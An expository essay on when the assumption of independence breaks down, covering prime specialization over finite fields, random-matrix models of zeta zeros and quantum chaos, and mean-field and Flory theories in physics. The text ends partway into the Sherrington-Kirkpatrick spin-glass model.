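Mathematicians often study questions about primes by replacing whole numbers with polynomials over a finite field. In the field with three elements, we add and multiply 0, 1 and 2 and keep the remainder on division by 3. A polynomial in u is irreducible if it is not a product of polynomials of lower degree. Irreducible polynomials play the role of primes. About one in n polynomials of degree n is irreducible.

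The Bateman-Horn conjecture predicts how often a formula such as n² + 1 gives a prime when n is a whole number. Like the prime-tuples conjecture, it starts from the density of primes and corrects for divisibility by each prime. The same method gives a prediction when polynomials replace whole numbers. Conrad, Conrad and Gross (2008), in *Prime specialization in genus 0*, found families where this prediction is wrong.

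One example is g³ + u over the field with three elements, where g is any polynomial in u of degree n. The recipe makes no correction here, because an irreducible polynomial with N possible remainders divides g³ + u for exactly one of the N remainders g can have, the same proportion as for a random polynomial. There are 2 × 3ⁿ choices of g, and g³ + u has degree 3n, so about 2 × 3ⁿ/(3n) of the values should be irreducible. Conrad's *Irreducible Values of Polynomials* compares this estimate with the actual counts.

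| Degree of g | Predicted | Actual | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 81,760 | 82,140 | 1.005 |
| 14 | 227,760 | 455,256 | 1.999 |
| 15 | 637,729 | 637,440 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 1,793,613 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio cycles through 1, 2, 1 and 0. The cause is the polynomial version of the Möbius function μ, with irreducible factors in place of prime factors. For whole numbers, there is no known general way to calculate μ without factoring. Over a finite field with an odd number of elements, there is a formula:

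μ(h) = (−1)^(degree of h) × χ(D)

Here D is the discriminant of h, which we can calculate from the coefficients of h. The value χ(D) is +1 if D is a nonzero square in the field, −1 if D is not a square, and 0 if D is 0.

The discriminant depends on the derivative of h at its roots. The derivative of g³ + u is 3g²g′ + 1, and 3 equals 0 in this field, so the derivative is always 1. The discriminant therefore depends only on the degree and leading coefficient of g, and so does μ:

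- If the degree is a multiple of 4, μ is always +1. Every value has an even number of irreducible factors, so none is irreducible.
- If the degree is even but not a multiple of 4, μ is always −1. The prediction presumes that only half the values have an odd number of factors, so the actual count is twice as high.
- If the degree is odd, μ is +1 for one of the two possible leading coefficients and −1 for the other. One gives no irreducible values and the other gives twice as many as predicted.

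In odd degrees, the total agrees with the prediction only because two large errors cancel, so someone who checked only those degrees would have thought the independence assumption worked.

Conrad and colleagues correct the prediction by multiplying it by 1 minus the average of the nonzero values of μ. If μ is −1 and +1 equally often, the average is 0 and the prediction stays the same. If μ is always +1, the factor is 0, and if it is always −1, the factor is 2. For g¹² + (u + 1)g⁶ + u⁴ over the same field, μ is −1 twice as often as +1, so the average is −1/3 and the factor is 4/3. At degree 16 there are 1,914,254 irreducible values, which is 1.332 times the original prediction.

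This correction fails for some examples. For g⁹ + (2u² + u)g⁶ + (2u + 2)g³ + u² + 2u + 1, μ is +1 and −1 equally often in every degree from 2 up, so the correction factor would be 1. But there are no irreducible values when the degree of g leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and about twice as many as predicted when it leaves remainder 3. In the degrees with no irreducible values, μ is −1 only when u − 1 or u − 2 divides the value, so those values aren't irreducible either. Conrad and colleagues therefore leave out values with these factors before taking the average. The factor is then 0, 1, 2 and 1 for remainders 1, 2, 3 and 0, which matches the counts.

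They proved that the correction factor eventually repeats every 1, 2 or 4 degrees for formulas in which g appears only in powers that are multiples of p. Here p is the number that equals 0 in the field, which is 3 in these examples. When p is 2, the powers must be multiples of 4. They also proved that if the factor is 0 for a large degree, the formula has no irreducible values in that degree. Where the factor is not 0, the corrected counts fit their data very well, but they did not prove that these counts are right.

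They discovered the problem by comparing predictions with counts, though an example had been available for decades. In 1962 Richard Swan showed that g⁸ + u³ is never irreducible over the field with two elements. Conrad writes that nobody seems to have noticed that this contradicted the expected conjecture.

The calculation for g³ + u relies on 3 being equal to 0, which has no counterpart among whole numbers. Conrad expects μ to average to zero over the values of whole-number polynomials. For n³ + 2n + 1, the average of μ over n up to a million is 0.00028. *Möbius cancellation on polynomial sequences and the quadratic Bateman-Horn conjecture* (2020), by Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman, proves the uncorrected prediction in the quadratic case for some finite fields, after showing that the values of μ cancel there.

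## When do random matrices describe zeros and energy levels, and when do they not?

A random matrix is a square table of numbers drawn independently at random. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain vectors without turning them, are not independent, because they repel each other. The possible energies of a quantum system are eigenvalues, and physicists model complicated systems by drawing the matrix at random.

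A matrix with two rows is enough to show where the repulsion comes from. Put a and b on the diagonal and c + id and c − id in the other two places, where a, b, c and d are independent normal random numbers. The distance between the two eigenvalues is

√((a − b)² + 4c² + 4d²)

This is close to zero only if a − b, c and d are all close to zero. The probability that all three lie within a small distance s of zero is proportional to s³, so halving s makes close pairs eight times rarer. If we placed two levels independently on a line, the probability that they fell within s of each other would be proportional to s, so halving s would make close pairs only twice as rare.

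In large matrices of this kind, the chance that a gap between neighbouring eigenvalues is less than s times the average is about 1.1s³ for small s. For independent levels it is 1 − e^(−s), or about s. As Bourgade and Keating (2010) explain in *Quantum chaos, random matrix theory, and the Riemann ζ-function*, several groups of mathematicians proved that nearby eigenvalues have the same correlations for a very wide range of distributions besides the normal, as long as the entries are independent.

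### The zeros of the zeta function keep apart

The zeros of the zeta function have heights 14.13, 21.02 and so on. At height t the average gap between them is 2π/ln(t/2π), so we measure distances in average gaps. In the early 1970s Hugh Montgomery conjectured that, at a distance of u average gaps from a typical zero, the density of other zeros is

1 − (sin πu / πu)²

times the overall density. If the zeros were independent, this pair correlation would be 1 at every distance. Montgomery's formula gives 0.03 at a tenth of an average gap, 0.59 at half a gap and 1 at a full gap. He mentioned it over tea in Princeton to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised the formula for the eigenvalues of random matrices.

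Montgomery proved part of the conjecture by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge has since proved. Montgomery's theorem covers averages of the pair correlation over smooth weights made only of waves longer than the average gap. This rules out independent zeros but does not prove the formula. The theorem is also consistent with the Alternative Hypothesis, in which every gap is close to a multiple of half the average gap. *Pair Correlation Conjecture for the zeros of the Riemann zeta-function II* (2025) examines what that hypothesis would imply. *Surfaces Associated to Zeros of Automorphic L-functions* (October 2026) still lists Montgomery's formula as a conjecture.

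There is also a heuristic derivation from the primes. We can rewrite the formula as

1 − 1/(2π²u²) + cos(2πu)/(2π²u²)

Bourgade and Keating get the middle term by pairing each prime with itself, which requires only the prime number theorem. The last term comes from pairs of different primes that lie close together. If we assume these primes are independent, as the Cramér model does, this term disappears and the density becomes negative for u below 0.225, which is impossible. The Hardy-Littlewood corrections for small primes restore the term. The repulsion between zeros therefore depends on the same corrections that raise the twin-prime estimate.

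In *On the Distribution of Spacings Between Zeros of the Zeta Function*, Odlyzko (1987) tested the random-matrix prediction on the first 100,000 zeros and on the 100,000 zeros after the trillionth.

| | Independent levels | Random matrices | First 100,000 zeros | 100,000 zeros after the trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps below 0.05 of the average | 4,877 | 13.7 | 11 | 18 |
| Gaps below 0.1 of the average | 9,516 | 108.8 | 79 | 124 |
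| Variance of the gaps | 1 | 0.180 | 0.161 | 0.176 |

Independent levels would produce about 77 times as many gaps below 0.1 as the higher set contains. The random-matrix prediction is close, and it fits better at greater heights. Odlyzko compared the share of gaps below each size with the predicted share. The largest discrepancy was 2.1 percentage points for the first 100,000 zeros and 0.45 for the higher set.

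He worried that the higher set had slightly too many small gaps, because a lasting excess would cast doubt on Montgomery's conjecture. But the observed count of 124 is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the expected 108.8, which is weak evidence of an excess. Bourgade and Keating reproduce his later histogram of a billion gaps near the 1.3 × 10¹⁶th zero and call the random-matrix model remarkably accurate.

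The number of zeros up to a given height is even more regular than the gaps between zeros. A smooth formula approximates this number, and its largest recorded error in calculations covering the first 1.5 billion zeros was about 2.3. If the zeros were independent, the typical error after 1.5 billion of them would be about 39,000.

### Individual primes show at long range

The random-matrix prediction fails for gaps that are far apart. Dyson guessed that in a random matrix the covariance between one gap and the gap k places later is about −1/(2π²k²), because a large gap leaves less room for the gaps near it. For neighbouring gaps after the trillionth zero, Odlyzko measured −0.058, compared with a prediction of −0.051. At k = 55 he measured −0.0102, compared with a prediction of −0.00002, and at k = 963 he measured −0.0062, where the prediction is practically zero. Random noise would typically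 produce values of about 0.0005.

These distant links come from the primes. Each prime p adds a wave to the number of zeros up to height t, proportional to sin(t ln p)/√p. Near the trillionth zero, the wave for 2 repeats every 35.3 gaps, the wave for 3 every 22.3 and the wave for 5 every 15.2. Over 55 gaps, these waves go through about 1.6, 2.5 and 3.6 periods, so all three end up close to the opposite phase. Where they enlarge one gap, they therefore tend to shrink the gap 55 places later. When Odlyzko split the sequence of gaps into frequencies, he found sharp peaks for exactly the primes and prime powers up to 19.

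In 1988 the physicist Michael Berry worked out where the random-matrix description should end. Lugar, Milinovich and Quesada-Herrera (2022) state his conjecture precisely in *On the number variance of zeta zeros and a conjecture of Berry*. Consider intervals near height T that contain L zeros on average, and let V be the variance of the actual number. For independent zeros, V would equal L. Berry's conjecture has two ranges:

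- If L is much smaller than ln T, V is the same as for random matrices. Once L is more than a few, this is about (ln(2πL) + 1.58)/π².
- If L is comparable to ln T or larger, V is a sum of waves from individual primes and prime powers. It oscillates instead of continuing to grow with L.

An interval with ln T zeros is about 2π long at any height T. The wave for the prime 2 has length 9.1, so an interval of this size is long enough for single waves to affect the number of zeros in it. In Odlyzko's higher set of zeros, V rose until L was about 13 and then fell slightly. In the random-matrix formula, V is 0.61 at L = 13 and keeps rising as L increases.

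If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the short-range part of Berry's conjecture follows from a strong form of Montgomery's conjecture. For the long-range part, Lugar and colleagues also need a conjecture about pairs of zeros a fixed distance apart. Their result covers L up to nearly (ln T)^(4/3).

Primes also have a small effect on the correlations between nearby zeros. For 200 million zeros near the 10²³rd zero, the measured pair correlation differs slightly from Montgomery's formula. Bourgade and Keating show that a correction calculated from the primes reproduces this difference, which should vanish as the height of the zeros increases.

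### Predicting the size of the zeta function

Random matrices also predict how large |ζ(1/2 + it)| is on average. In *Random Matrix Theory and ζ(1/2 + it)*, Keating and Snaith (2000) modeled the zeta function near height T as a polynomial whose N zeros are the eigenvalues of a random unitary matrix. These eigenvalues lie on a circle and repel each other as those of the matrices above do. Setting N = ln(T/2π) makes the average gap between eigenvalues match the average gap between zeta zeros.

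On the circle, the average of the polynomial's squared size is N + 1. If we placed the N zeros independently, the average would be 2^N, because each zero would contribute a factor of 2. Near the trillionth zero, N is about 24, so the two averages are about 25 and 17 million. In 1918 Hardy and Littlewood proved that the average of |ζ(1/2 + it)|² for t up to T is about ln T, which matches the average for repelling zeros. With independent zeros, it would grow like T^0.69.

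For higher powers, Keating and Snaith found that the polynomial's size raised to the power 2k averages about f(k)N^(k²), where f(k) is the product of j!/(j + k)! for j from 0 to k − 1. For k = 2, f(k) is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. But A. E. Ingham had proved in 1926 that the average of |ζ|⁴ is about (ln T)⁴/(2π²), and the coefficient 1/(2π²) is 39% smaller than 1/12.

The missing factor comes from the primes, which are not part of the random matrix model. For each k, it is a product a(k) over all primes. For k = 2, each prime p contributes 1 − 1/p², and the product is 6/π², or about 0.61. Multiplying this by 1/12 gives exactly Ingham's constant.

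| Average of | Matrix factor f(k) | Prime factor a(k) | Power of ln T | Is the constant proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|ζ\|² | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, 1918 |
| \|ζ\|⁴ | 1/12 | 0.61 | 4 | Yes, 1926 |
| \|ζ\|⁶ | 42/9! | 0.049 | 9 | No |
| \|ζ\|⁸ | 24,024/16! | 0.0002 | 16 | No |

Checking only the average of |ζ|² would not show that the matrix model lacks anything, but for |ζ|⁶, leaving out the primes makes the prediction 20 times too large. The matrix factors have independent support, since Brian Conrey, Amit Ghosh and Steven Gonek obtained 42 and 24,024 by arguments from number theory.

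Keating and Snaith thought it plausible that the average splits into a matrix factor and a prime factor. Gonek, Hughes and Keating (2005), in *A Hybrid Euler-Hadamard product formula for the Riemann zeta function*, identified the presumption of independence behind this. They proved that ζ(1/2 + it) is approximately P × Z, where P is a product over the primes up to some limit X and Z depends mainly on the zeros within about 1/ln X of t. Their estimate has three parts:

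1. The average of |P| to the power 2k is about a(k)(e^γ ln X)^(k²), where γ is Euler's constant. They proved this.
2. The average of |Z| to the power 2k should be about f(k)(ln T/(e^γ ln X))^(k²), if the zeros behave like eigenvalues.
3. The average of the product should be the product of the averages. They call this the Splitting Conjecture.

When we multiply the two averages, X cancels, which leaves a(k)f(k)(ln T)^(k²).

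The third step is plausible even though the primes and the zeros determine each other, because P changes slowly compared with the pattern of nearby zeros. X is less than (ln T)², so the waves from the primes in P are at least π/ln ln T long, while the average gap between zeros is only 2π/ln T. Berry's conjecture also implies that the short-range pattern hardly depends on individual primes.

Gonek and colleagues proved the second and third steps for k = 1 and k = 2. *On the splitting conjecture in the hybrid model* (2021) shows that, if the Riemann hypothesis holds, the splitting is correct for other powers up to a constant factor, but the constants themselves are unproved. In October 2026, a month before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, de Faveri and Pandey lowered an upper bound for the sixth moment in *The sixth moment of the Riemann zeta function*, but their bound still grows like a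 power of T. The hypothesis gives a much better bound, because Soundararajan had shown that it implies the average of |ζ|⁶ is at most (ln T)⁹ times a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of ln T.

Calculations support the constant for |ζ|⁶. Bourgade and Keating report that a refined prediction, which includes the lower powers of ln T, differs by 0.002% from the computed total of |ζ|⁶ up to t = 2,350,000. Hiary and Odlyzko (2010), in *The zeta function on the critical line*, found that high moments vary substantially from one block of zeros to the next, even for blocks of a billion zeros near zero number 10²³. This variation limits how well calculations at greater heights can test the predictions.

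### The largest value in a short interval

Suppose we pick a random height near T and look for the largest value of |ζ| within a distance of 1 of it. Atle Selberg proved that ln |ζ| at a random height is approximately normal, with mean 0 and variance ½ ln ln T. Values at heights much closer together than 1/ln T are nearly equal, so the interval contains about ln T separate values. We can estimate the largest by assuming that these values are independent.

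The chance that one value of ln |ζ| exceeds ln ln T − c is roughly e^(2c)/(ln T × √(ln ln T)). Among ln T values, we therefore expect about e^(2c)/√(ln ln T) to exceed this level. That number is 1 when c = ¼ ln ln ln T, so the estimate for the largest value of ln |ζ| is

ln ln T − ¼ ln ln ln T

In *Freezing Transition, Characteristic Polynomials of Random Matrices, and the Riemann Zeta-Function* (2012), Fyodorov, Hiary and Keating used random matrices and physical models of random energy landscapes to predict −¾ instead of −¼. *The distribution of values of zeta and L-functions* (2021) attributes the flaw in the simpler estimate to correlations between nearby values of the zeta function.

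The correlation has a tree structure. We can approximate ln |ζ| by a sum of waves, one for each prime, and sort the primes into about ln ln T groups so that ln p grows by a factor of e from each group to the next. Each group contributes about ½ to the variance. At two points a distance h apart, the groups with ln p well below 1/h contribute almost the same amount, and the groups with ln p well above 1/h contribute unrelated amounts. The two points therefore share a branch of the tree for about the first ln(1/h) groups and are on separate branches after that.

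After j generations the tree has only about e^j branches, and the largest running total among them is about j. A point whose total ends near ln ln T must therefore have had a running total below about j at every generation j. If the values were independent, each would have its own running total, and many of the highest would have exceeded this limit along the way. A random walk that ends near the limit after n steps has only about a 1/n chance of having stayed below it throughout. Here n is ln ln T, so we divide the expected number of high values by ln ln T. That number is then 1 when e^(2c) = (ln ln T)^(3/2), which gives c = ¾ ln ln ln T.

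Correlation makes the values above the level −¼ ln ln ln T cluster, so a few intervals contain many and most contain none. The average number per interval doesn't change, but it is a poor guide to a typical interval.

Computation alone could hardly have settled the question. The two predictions for |ζ| differ by a factor of √(ln ln T), which is only about 2 at T = 10²². But there are proofs:

- *Maximum of the Riemann zeta function on a short interval* (2016), by Louis-Pierre Arguin and four colleagues, establishes the leading term, ln ln T.
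- Harper (2019), in *On the partition function of the Riemann zeta function*, proved an upper bound with the term −¾ ln ln ln T, which rules out −¼.
- Arguin, Bourgade and Radziwiłł (2020), in *The Fyodorov-Hiary-Keating Conjecture. I*, showed that |ζ| exceeds e^y ln T/(ln ln T)^(3/4) in a share of intervals no larger than a constant times ye^(−2y), for every y from 1 up.
- Arguin, Bourgade and Radziwiłł (2023), in *The Fyodorov-Hiary-Keating Conjecture. II*, proved the matching lower bound. The largest value therefore stays within a constant factor of ln T/(ln ln T)^(3/4) in as large a share of intervals as we like, if we choose the constant accordingly.

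In intervals that shrink as T grows, all the points share their early generations. *The Fyodorov–Hiary–Keating Conjecture on Mesoscopic Intervals* (Arguin and Hamdan, 2024) proves an upper bound that includes an extra random factor for the whole interval because of these shared generations.

### Chaotic surfaces whose levels look independent

Physicists also use random matrices to predict the energy levels of a quantum particle in a container, or billiard. In a rectangular billiard, the particle's classical motion is regular, and each energy depends on two whole numbers, one for each direction. Neighbouring levels usually have very different pairs, so they have little connection to each other. In 1977 Berry and Michael Tabor conjectured that the levels of a typical regular system behave as if they were independent.

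A few years later, Oriol Bohigas, Marie-Joya Giannoni and Charles Schmit conjectured that the energy levels of chaotic systems repel each other like the eigenvalues of random matrices. They tested this on Sinai's billiard, a square with a circular obstacle in the middle, where small differences in a particle's starting direction grow rapidly. The gaps between its energy levels matched those of random matrices with real entries, which are the right kind when the motion is equally possible in reverse. In the matrix with two rows, real entries mean that d is zero, so only two numbers have to be small for the eigenvalues to be close, which makes the repulsion weaker but still clear.

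The conjecture fails on arithmetic surfaces. These have constant negative curvature, meaning they curve like a saddle at every point, and their geometry comes from matrices with whole-number entries. A particle moving freely on one is as chaotic as any known system, but according to *Quantum and Arithmetical Chaos*, the first large calculations for some of these surfaces gave energy levels that looked nearly independent.

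One explanation uses closed paths, which return to their starting point and repeat. The Selberg trace formula expresses the energy levels as a sum of waves, one for each closed path, with a frequency that depends on the path's length. To derive random-matrix behaviour, physicists assume that waves from different paths are unrelated and mostly cancel when averaged. On an arithmetic surface, huge numbers of paths share exactly the same length, so their waves reinforce each other.

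We can see why on the modular surface, which comes from two-by-two matrices of whole numbers. Each closed path corresponds to such a matrix, and its length l satisfies 2 cosh(l/2) = |t|, where t is the sum of the two diagonal entries. Since t is a whole number, the roughly 25 million closed paths of length up to 20 have only about 22,000 possible lengths, so on average more than 1,000 paths share each length. *Distribution of Eigenvalues for the Modular Group* attributes the apparent independence of the levels to the combined interference of these paths. For the zeta function, primes play the role of closed paths and the length of a prime p is ln p, so no two primes have the same length.

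The other explanation is hidden symmetry. In a container with mirror symmetry, every standing wave is either even or odd, and the two kinds do not influence each other. This makes c and d zero in the two-row matrix, so its eigenvalues are a and b, which don't repel because they are independent. Arithmetic surfaces have infinitely many similar operations, called Hecke operators, which do not correspond to any reflection or rotation of the surface. *Some Studies on Arithmetical Chaos in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* describes them as pseudosymmetries that constrain the energy levels.

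Combining unrelated sets of zeros has a similar effect. Bourgade and Keating point out that the zeros of a product of two different Dirichlet L-functions should look like two independent sets superimposed. Zeros repel each other only when they come from the same function.

Physicists now usually state the conjecture for "generic" chaotic systems, which excludes arithmetic surfaces. Whether a surface is arithmetic depends on its geometry, so we can check before calculating any levels. Otherwise, "generic" could exclude every counterexample, making the conjecture hard to refute. *Quantum and Arithmetical Chaos* reports that, among triangular billiards on surfaces of constant negative curvature, every one with nearly independent levels was on the list of arithmetic triangles.

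## When does mean-field theory give the right answer in physics?

Mean-field theory keeps the original system but replaces the fluctuating influence of each part's neighbours with their average influence, whereas a random matrix replaces a whole system that is too complicated to solve. The French physicist Pierre Weiss introduced the idea of mean-field theory in 1907 to explain why iron stops being magnetic above a certain temperature.

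The standard test case is the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each point of a lattice has a spin of +1 (up) or −1 (down). Two neighbouring spins add −J to the energy if they agree and +J if they disagree. At temperature T, an arrangement with energy E occurs with probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. At high temperatures about half the spins point each way, but at low temperatures most may point the same way, which makes the average spin, called the magnetisation m, nonzero.

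Kenna and Berche (2024), in *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension*, derive the mean-field prediction by writing each spin as m plus a deviation. For two neighbours,

s₁s₂ = m² + m(s₁ − m) + m(s₂ − m) + (s₁ − m)(s₂ − m)

Mean-field theory drops the last product, whose average is the covariance of the two spins. This step assumes that the spins are independent. The remaining energy has no products of different spins, so each spin behaves as if it were alone in a magnetic field of strength zJm, where z is its number of neighbours.

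A lone spin in a field h is up with probability proportional to e^(h/kT) and down with probability proportional to e^(−h/kT), so its average is tanh(h/kT). This average must equal m, which gives

m = tanh(zJm/kT)

The value m = 0 always solves this equation. If kT is below zJ, there are two more solutions, one positive and one negative, and the magnet settles into one of them. The predicted transition temperature T_c is therefore zJ/k. Just below T_c, the approximation tanh x ≈ x − x³/3 gives m ≈ √(3(1 − T/T_c)), so the magnetisation grows as (T_c − T)^(1/2).

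### Temperatures and exponents

Mean-field theory gives an exponent of 1/2 for every lattice. The table gives temperatures in units of J/k. The true temperatures for three or more dimensions come from simulations, and the exponents for four and five dimensions come from theory.

| Lattice | Neighbours | Mean-field T_c | True T_c | True exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2 | no transition | none |
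| Square | 4 | 4 | 2.269 | 1/8 |
| Cubic | 6 | 6 | 4.512 | 0.326 |
| Four dimensions | 8 | 8 | 6.680 | 1/2, with a logarithmic correction |
| Five dimensions | 10 | 10 | 8.778 | 1/2 |

The values for the square lattice come from Lars Onsager's exact solution, which *The Hobbyhorse of Magnetic Systems* (2016) compares with mean-field theory. The three-dimensional value, 0.3264, is the product of two other exponents that Chang, Dommes and colleagues calculated very precisely in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024). This three-dimensional exponent also describes how the densities of water and steam separate just below water's critical point.

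The predicted temperature is 76% too high for the square lattice, 33% for the cubic lattice and 14% in five dimensions. The prediction improves because the sum of many neighbours fluctuates less, relative to its size, than the sum of a few. But the prediction depends only on the number of neighbours. Each spin has six neighbours in both the cubic lattice and the two-dimensional triangular lattice, so mean-field theory predicts a temperature of 6 for both. The true value for the triangular lattice is 3.641.

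Mean-field theory's exponent for the magnetisation is exactly right in five dimensions, where its transition temperature is still 14% off, but badly wrong in two. On the square lattice, where the true exponent is 1/8, the magnetisation is already 0.69 at 1% below the transition temperature. Mean-field theory gives 0.17 at 1% below its own transition temperature.

Onsager's solution also gives the size of the covariance that mean-field theory drops. At the true transition temperature of the square lattice, m is zero but the average of s₁s₂ for two neighbours is 0.71, so they agree 85% of the time. Spins form large aligned patches even when the magnet as a whole has no preferred direction. In mean-field theory, neighbours can agree more than half the time only if the whole magnet is magnetised.

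Mean-field theory predicts a phase transition that does not exist in the one-dimensional Ising model. *A brief account of the Ising and Ising-like models* (2015) calls this the theory's principal artefact. At half the predicted transition temperature, mean-field theory gives a magnetisation of 0.96. In the exact solution, two neighbouring spins disagree with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, independently of the other pairs. The chain therefore breaks into alternating runs of up spins and down spins, each about eight spins long on average, and the magnetisation is zero.

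### Why four dimensions is the boundary

In 1960 the Soviet physicist Vitaly Ginzburg published a test of whether the dropped fluctuations matter. It compares the fluctuations in a block of spins with the magnetisation, using only mean-field theory's own predictions. Let t be the distance from the transition as a fraction of T_c, and let d be the number of dimensions. Leaving out constant factors, the argument goes as follows:

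1. Spins noticeably affect each other up to a distance called the correlation length, which mean-field theory predicts to be 1/√t. A block of this width contains t^(−d/2) spins.
2. The covariances of one spin with all the others add up to 1/t.
3. The variance of the block's average spin is this sum divided by the number of spins, or t^(d/2 − 1).
4. For mean-field theory to be consistent, this variance must be much smaller than m², which is t. The ratio of the two is t^(d/2 − 2).

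In five dimensions the ratio is √t, which shrinks to zero at the transition. In three dimensions it is 1/√t, which grows without limit, so mean-field theory is not self-consistent close enough to the transition. In four dimensions the powers of t cancel, and a finer calculation gives the logarithmic correction in the table.

We can therefore use the criterion to detect a bad approximation without knowing the true answer. An approximation that passes can still make some wrong predictions, as mean-field theory does for the transition temperature in five dimensions.

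### Why superconductors obey mean-field theory

We can also use the Ginzburg criterion to estimate how close to the transition a three-dimensional material must be before mean-field theory fails. The Ginzburg number is roughly the value of t at which fluctuations become as important as the mean-field part. It is tiny if the correlation length is much larger than the distance between atoms, because each block then averages over a huge number of particles.

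The standard theory of conventional superconductors, which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957, is a mean-field theory. Electrons in these metals form pairs much larger than the distance between atoms. *Fluctuation Phenomena in Superconductors* puts the coherence length, the basic scale of the correlations, at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ centimetres, compared with 10⁻⁸ centimetres between atoms. A cube one coherence length wide therefore contains between a million and a trillion atoms.

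According to *Thermal Color-superconducting Fluctuations in Dense Quark Matter*, the Ginzburg number of a clean conventional superconductor is about 80(T_c/T_F)⁴, where T_c is the transition temperature and T_F is the typical energy of the electrons expressed as a temperature, often around 100,000 degrees. For a metal that becomes superconducting at 10 degrees above absolute zero, T_c/T_F is about 10⁻⁴ and the Ginzburg number is about 10⁻¹⁴. Mean-field theory should then fail only within about 10⁻¹³ degrees of the transition, which no experiment can resolve.

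High-temperature superconductors have much shorter coherence lengths. *Finite-size and Fluctuation Effects on Phase Transition and Critical Phenomena* (2013) gives Ginzburg numbers of 0.01 to 0.1 for the best-known family, which becomes superconducting at around 90 degrees above absolute zero. Fluctuations should therefore matter within about 1 to 9 degrees of the transition, which experiments can easily reach. For superfluid helium-4, the Ginzburg number is about 1, so mean-field theory is not reliable anywhere near the transition.

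### Flory's polymer and its cancelling errors

A polymer is a long chain of small units called monomers. If each link pointed in a random direction independently of the others, the chain would be a random walk, and its typical size R would grow like √N, where N is the number of monomers. But two monomers cannot occupy the same place, so a real chain in a good solvent swells. Its size grows as R ~ N^ν, and the problem is to find the exponent ν.

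The chemist Paul Flory found an answer that takes one line of algebra. Bhattacharjee, Giacometti and Maritan (2013), in *Flory theory for Polymers*, derive it by adding an elastic term and a repulsion term. In terms of probabilities, and without constant factors, the two terms arise as follows:

- The probability that a random walk stretches to a size R much larger than √N is about e^(−R²/N).
- If the monomers were scattered independently through the volume R^d, each of roughly N² pairs would overlap with probability proportional to 1/R^d. If the pairs were also independent of each other, the probability of no overlap would be about e^(−N²/R^d).

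Multiplying the two probabilities presumes independence yet again. The most likely size is the one that minimises

R²/N + N²/R^d

Setting the derivative to zero gives R^(d+2) ~ N³, so ν = 3/(d + 2).

| Dimensions | Flory's ν | Accepted ν |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5876 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2, with a logarithmic correction |

Above four dimensions, the formula gives less than 1/2, which is impossible because repulsion cannot make a chain smaller than a random walk. The correct value there is 1/2. Four is again the boundary because the expected number of overlaps in a random walk, N²/R^d, grows with N below four dimensions and shrinks above. With R = √N, this number is N^(2 − d/2).

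In three dimensions, Clisby and Dünweg (2020), in *High-precision estimate of the hydrodynamic radius for self-avoiding walks*, simulated chains of up to 34 million monomers and found ν = 0.587597, with an uncertainty in the seventh decimal place. Flory's 0.6 is therefore slightly too high. From one monomer to 34 million, it overestimates the growth in size by a factor of 1.24, while the random-walk exponent underestimates it by a factor of 4.6. Older simulations gave estimates near 0.592, closer to Flory's value, which Li, in *Critical Exponents, Hyperscaling and Universal Amplitude Ratios*, attributes to a bias from short chains.

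Mathematicians have proved much less about self-avoiding walks, the lattice version of these chains. Takashi Hara and Gordon Slade proved the random-walk behaviour in five or more dimensions, as recounted in *Quantitative sub-ballisticity of self-avoiding walk on Z^d* (Arikök, Panagiotis and colleagues, 2026). For square and cubic lattices, the paper proves that a typical walk of n steps stays within a distance only barely smaller than n. It also mentions, as an alleged result, a much stronger bound that OpenAI released in October 2026 for the flat hexagonal lattice, about n^(3/4), which is the distance Flory's exponent predicts.

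Flory's exponents are accurate even though both terms in his free energy are far too large. At R = N^(3/5) in three dimensions, each term is about N^(1/5), which is about 16 for a chain of a million monomers. *On the absence of Flory terms in the energy* (des Cloizeaux, 1976) calculates the energy and entropy of a long chain and finds no term that grows like N^(1/5) or any other power of N with an exponent between 0 and 1.

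The repulsion term is too large because distant parts of a self-avoiding chain touch less often than independently scattered monomers would. The elastic term is too large because it measures how unlikely the size R is for a random walk, and a self-avoiding chain reaches that size without stretching. Jun and Ha, in *Remarks on Flory theory of a self-avoiding chain under cylindrical confinement*, credit the physicist Pierre-Gilles de Gennes with pointing out that these two overestimates cancel.

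Correcting only one term makes the result worse. If we replaced the repulsion term with a realistic number of distant contacts, which doesn't grow as a power of N, then R²/N could not grow as a power of N either, because the two terms have similar sizes at the minimum. The exponent would fall back to 1/2. *Flory theory revisited* (Orland, 1994) notes that attempts to improve either term have ruined the argument, and that a more systematic method by des Cloizeaux gave an exponent that was far too large.

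Orland derived Flory's formula by expanding in cumulants and keeping only the lowest order. This derivation gives the formula better justification but doesn't explain its accuracy, because the next corrections grow with N and eventually exceed the terms he kept. In *Eternally green Flory theory*, Grosberg (2023) writes that the reason for the accuracy is still not entirely clear to him.

He describes a case that shows how hard it is to tell in advance which version will work. For a chain of interlocked rings, researchers matched simulations by treating whole rings as the units in the elastic term but single monomers in the repulsion term. Using rings in both terms does not work at all, though it seems more logical.

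The cancellation also does not extend to other properties of the same chain. The spread in a long chain's size stays proportional to the size, but Jun and Ha point out that Flory's formula in three dimensions implies a relative spread that shrinks like N^(−1/10).

### A magnet where every spin affects every other

Mean-field theory is exact for an Ising model in which every pair of spins interacts equally, with a strength proportional to 1/N for N spins. Each spin then responds to the average of all the others, which barely fluctuates when N is large. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model that also connects every pair, but with random couplings. They intended it as a solvable model of a spin glass, a magnetic alloy in which the spins of some pairs of atoms tend to align and those of other pairs tend to point in opposite directions.

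In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the coupling J_ij between spins i and j is an independent normal random number with mean 0 and variance 1/N. The obvious mean-field equations, in units where k = 1, are

m_i = tanh((sum of J_ij m_j over all j)/T)

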